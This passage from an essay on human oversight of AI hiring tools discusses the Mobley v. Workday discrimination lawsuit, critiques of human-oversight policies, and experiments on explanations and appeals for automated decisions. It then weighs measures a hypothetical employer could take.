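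A federal court in California is now considering who is responsible for a rejection. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its hiring systems. According to the Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which convinced him that no person had read his application. He alleges disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantages protected groups, whether or not anyone intends it.

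A Workday spokesperson defended the company in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* by saying that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control". In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She decided only that Mobley's claim was plausible, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

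In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age-discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent much larger groups, possibly including millions of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the existing group. The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to consider Workday's role job by job. It also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs reply, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, that Workday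 used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court could decide for everyone at once whether it discriminates.

If Lin accepts Workday's argument, human involvement will make it harder for rejected applicants to sue together, even where recruiters rarely departed from the software's ranking. Each applicant would have to show what a particular recruiter did with a particular score, which applicants usually can't see.

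The federal discrimination laws in the case do not require a human reviewer, and a nominal one would not make a discriminatory result lawful. Employers may also be losing the option of blaming the software. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5 has barred them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

### Can a duty to add a human make things worse?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look safe enough to use. Officials and vendors can then blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

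Stricter wording does not fully answer this objection. The 2018 guidelines and the AI Act both require a competent reviewer with real authority, but professionals with the authority to change results have still made decisions worse.

Green would instead require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Only then could the agency submit the plan for public approval. An employer could adopt part of this idea. Tarn could test its recruiters on a few hundred old files with known outcomes, to check whether they improve on the system, before telling applicants that the recruiters are a safeguard.

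### What happens when people get a specific reason

Explanations have been tested more thoroughly than most other remedies. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an online experiment with 4,250 people chosen to match the German population by age, gender and education. Participants read letters giving official decisions on an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application for a master's course. Each letter either was signed by an official or stated that the decision was fully automated.

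The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, some participants saw only the refusal, and others also read that the city had followed the "applicable regulations". Another group learned the general rule for allocating places. The two most specific letters added details about the mother's own application. One said the centres she had chosen were full, and the other said she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

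Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the process from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table gives their regression results across the three cases.

| What the letter added to the refusal | Gain when a human decided | Gain when the decision was automated | Remaining advantage of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.58 |
| A mention of the regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
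| The general rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| The rule and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| The rule and the cause of the refusal | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |

Giving specific reasons improved the ratings of both human and automated decisions, but it helped automated ones more, which cut the advantage of human decisions by about two-thirds. By the same estimates, participants rated an automated refusal with a specific reason about 0.64 points fairer than an unexplained refusal by a human. An employer that can make only one improvement might therefore gain more from explaining its decisions than from adding a person.

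Specific reasons narrowed the gap in all three cases but did not always close it. For the university place, it fell to 0.06 or 0.08 points, depending on the type of reason, and for the asylum seeker's move it fell to about 0.2. The gaps left in these two cases could be due to chance, although the margin of error for the asylum case includes a gap of about 0.4. For the daycare place, the gap fell from 0.63 points with no reason to 0.26 or 0.36 but remained clear.

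Mentioning the regulations also raised ratings, although it explained nothing. When the decision was about a university place, participants rated a human decision about as fair with this phrase as with a specific reason. Higher ratings therefore don't prove that people have received a useful explanation.

The experiment did not test a hybrid of human and AI, and its decisions were about daycare places rather than jobs. Being told that a daycare centre is full is less personal than being told that another candidate was better. *Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in hiring with 921 participants. It compared rejections from an AI and from a human recruiter, with and without an explanation that used objective criteria to compare the applicant with other candidates.

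The explanation improved participants' ratings of the outcome, the process and their personal treatment, and made them more willing to recommend the employer. This held whether an AI or a human had made the decision. Malin and colleagues did not test hybrid decisions either, so nobody has shown that explanations work equally well when a person and an AI decide together.

EU law already points towards giving applicants specific reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how an automated decision used their data. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula is not enough.

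Some employers could not write such a letter honestly because their software, like the products Privacy International tried, doesn't show how it reached a score. A hybrid also makes the letter harder to write, because Tarn could rerun a fixed formula with an extra year of experience to see whether the applicant would have passed, but it can't rerun a recruiter's judgement.

### What makes a review worth having

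Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. The reviews varied in who carried them out, how they worked and how long they took. The type and speed of the review mattered more than who carried it out. People still preferred a human reviewer, but they also wanted to take part in the review and get a timely result.

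Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' conjoint experiment also valued appeals, opt-outs and, to a lesser extent, audits. Lyons and colleagues' results suggest that the details matter. If Tarn's human review accepts no new information and takes two months, by which time someone else will have the job, an applicant may prefer a quick automated review that lets her correct a wrong date.

### Applying this to a hybrid

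An employer that wants to answer the objections about inconsistency and responsibility has several measures to choose from. The evidence for them varies.

| Measure | Objection it addresses | Evidence for its effect on applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A specific reason for each rejection | Nobody answers for the result | Experiments by Henning and Langenbach and by Malin and colleagues, without hybrids |
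| A quick review in which the applicant can take part | Mistakes go uncorrected | Experiments on preferences, including Lyons and colleagues' |
| The same route for every applicant | Like applicants get unlike treatment | Inferred |
| Written grounds for every override | Recruiters can play favourites | Inferred |
| A named person who can change the result | Nobody answers for the result | Inferred |
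| A truthful account of what the human did | The review is a pretence | Inferred |

If every application follows the same route, chance no longer decides which applicants get a recruiter, but offering appeals conflicts with this. Tarn can reduce the conflict by checking whether the error behind each successful appeal also affected other applicants. For example, if a recruiter finds that the system ignored an applicant's foreign driving licence, Tarn should look for the same error in all 900 rejections and correct every case, including those of people who did not appeal.

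Written grounds would let Tarn check whether its recruiters waive a requirement for some applicants and not for others. They would also give Tarn the specific reason to include in the applicant's letter. But recruiters have an incentive to accept a score if they must write a paragraph to change it and need only click to accept it. Tarn could reduce that incentive by also asking for written grounds in a random sample of cases where recruiters agree with the system.

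Naming the person who signs the letter helps only if that person had control over the result. A junior recruiter who signs 900 automated rejections would take the blame for a system she could not correct. Tarn should name whoever chose the pass mark and can reverse a rejection. Henning and Langenbach's signed letters don't test whether this would help, because the signature was used to show that a human had decided, and no participants saw an unsigned human decision.

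Truthful disclosure may lose an employer some trust at first. Tarn might write to a rejected applicant that software scored her application, that no recruiter read it, and that a named manager will read it within a week if she asks. Job seekers strongly prefer a human decision, so many would probably like this letter less than a vague one saying that "our team" had considered them. But Tarn could lose more trust with the vague letter if applicants learned the truth.

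The AI Act will require part of this disclosure. Better Regulation's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* lists a duty to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. An employer could meet that duty by saying that AI assists its recruiters, without disclosing that the recruiters accept nearly everything it recommends.
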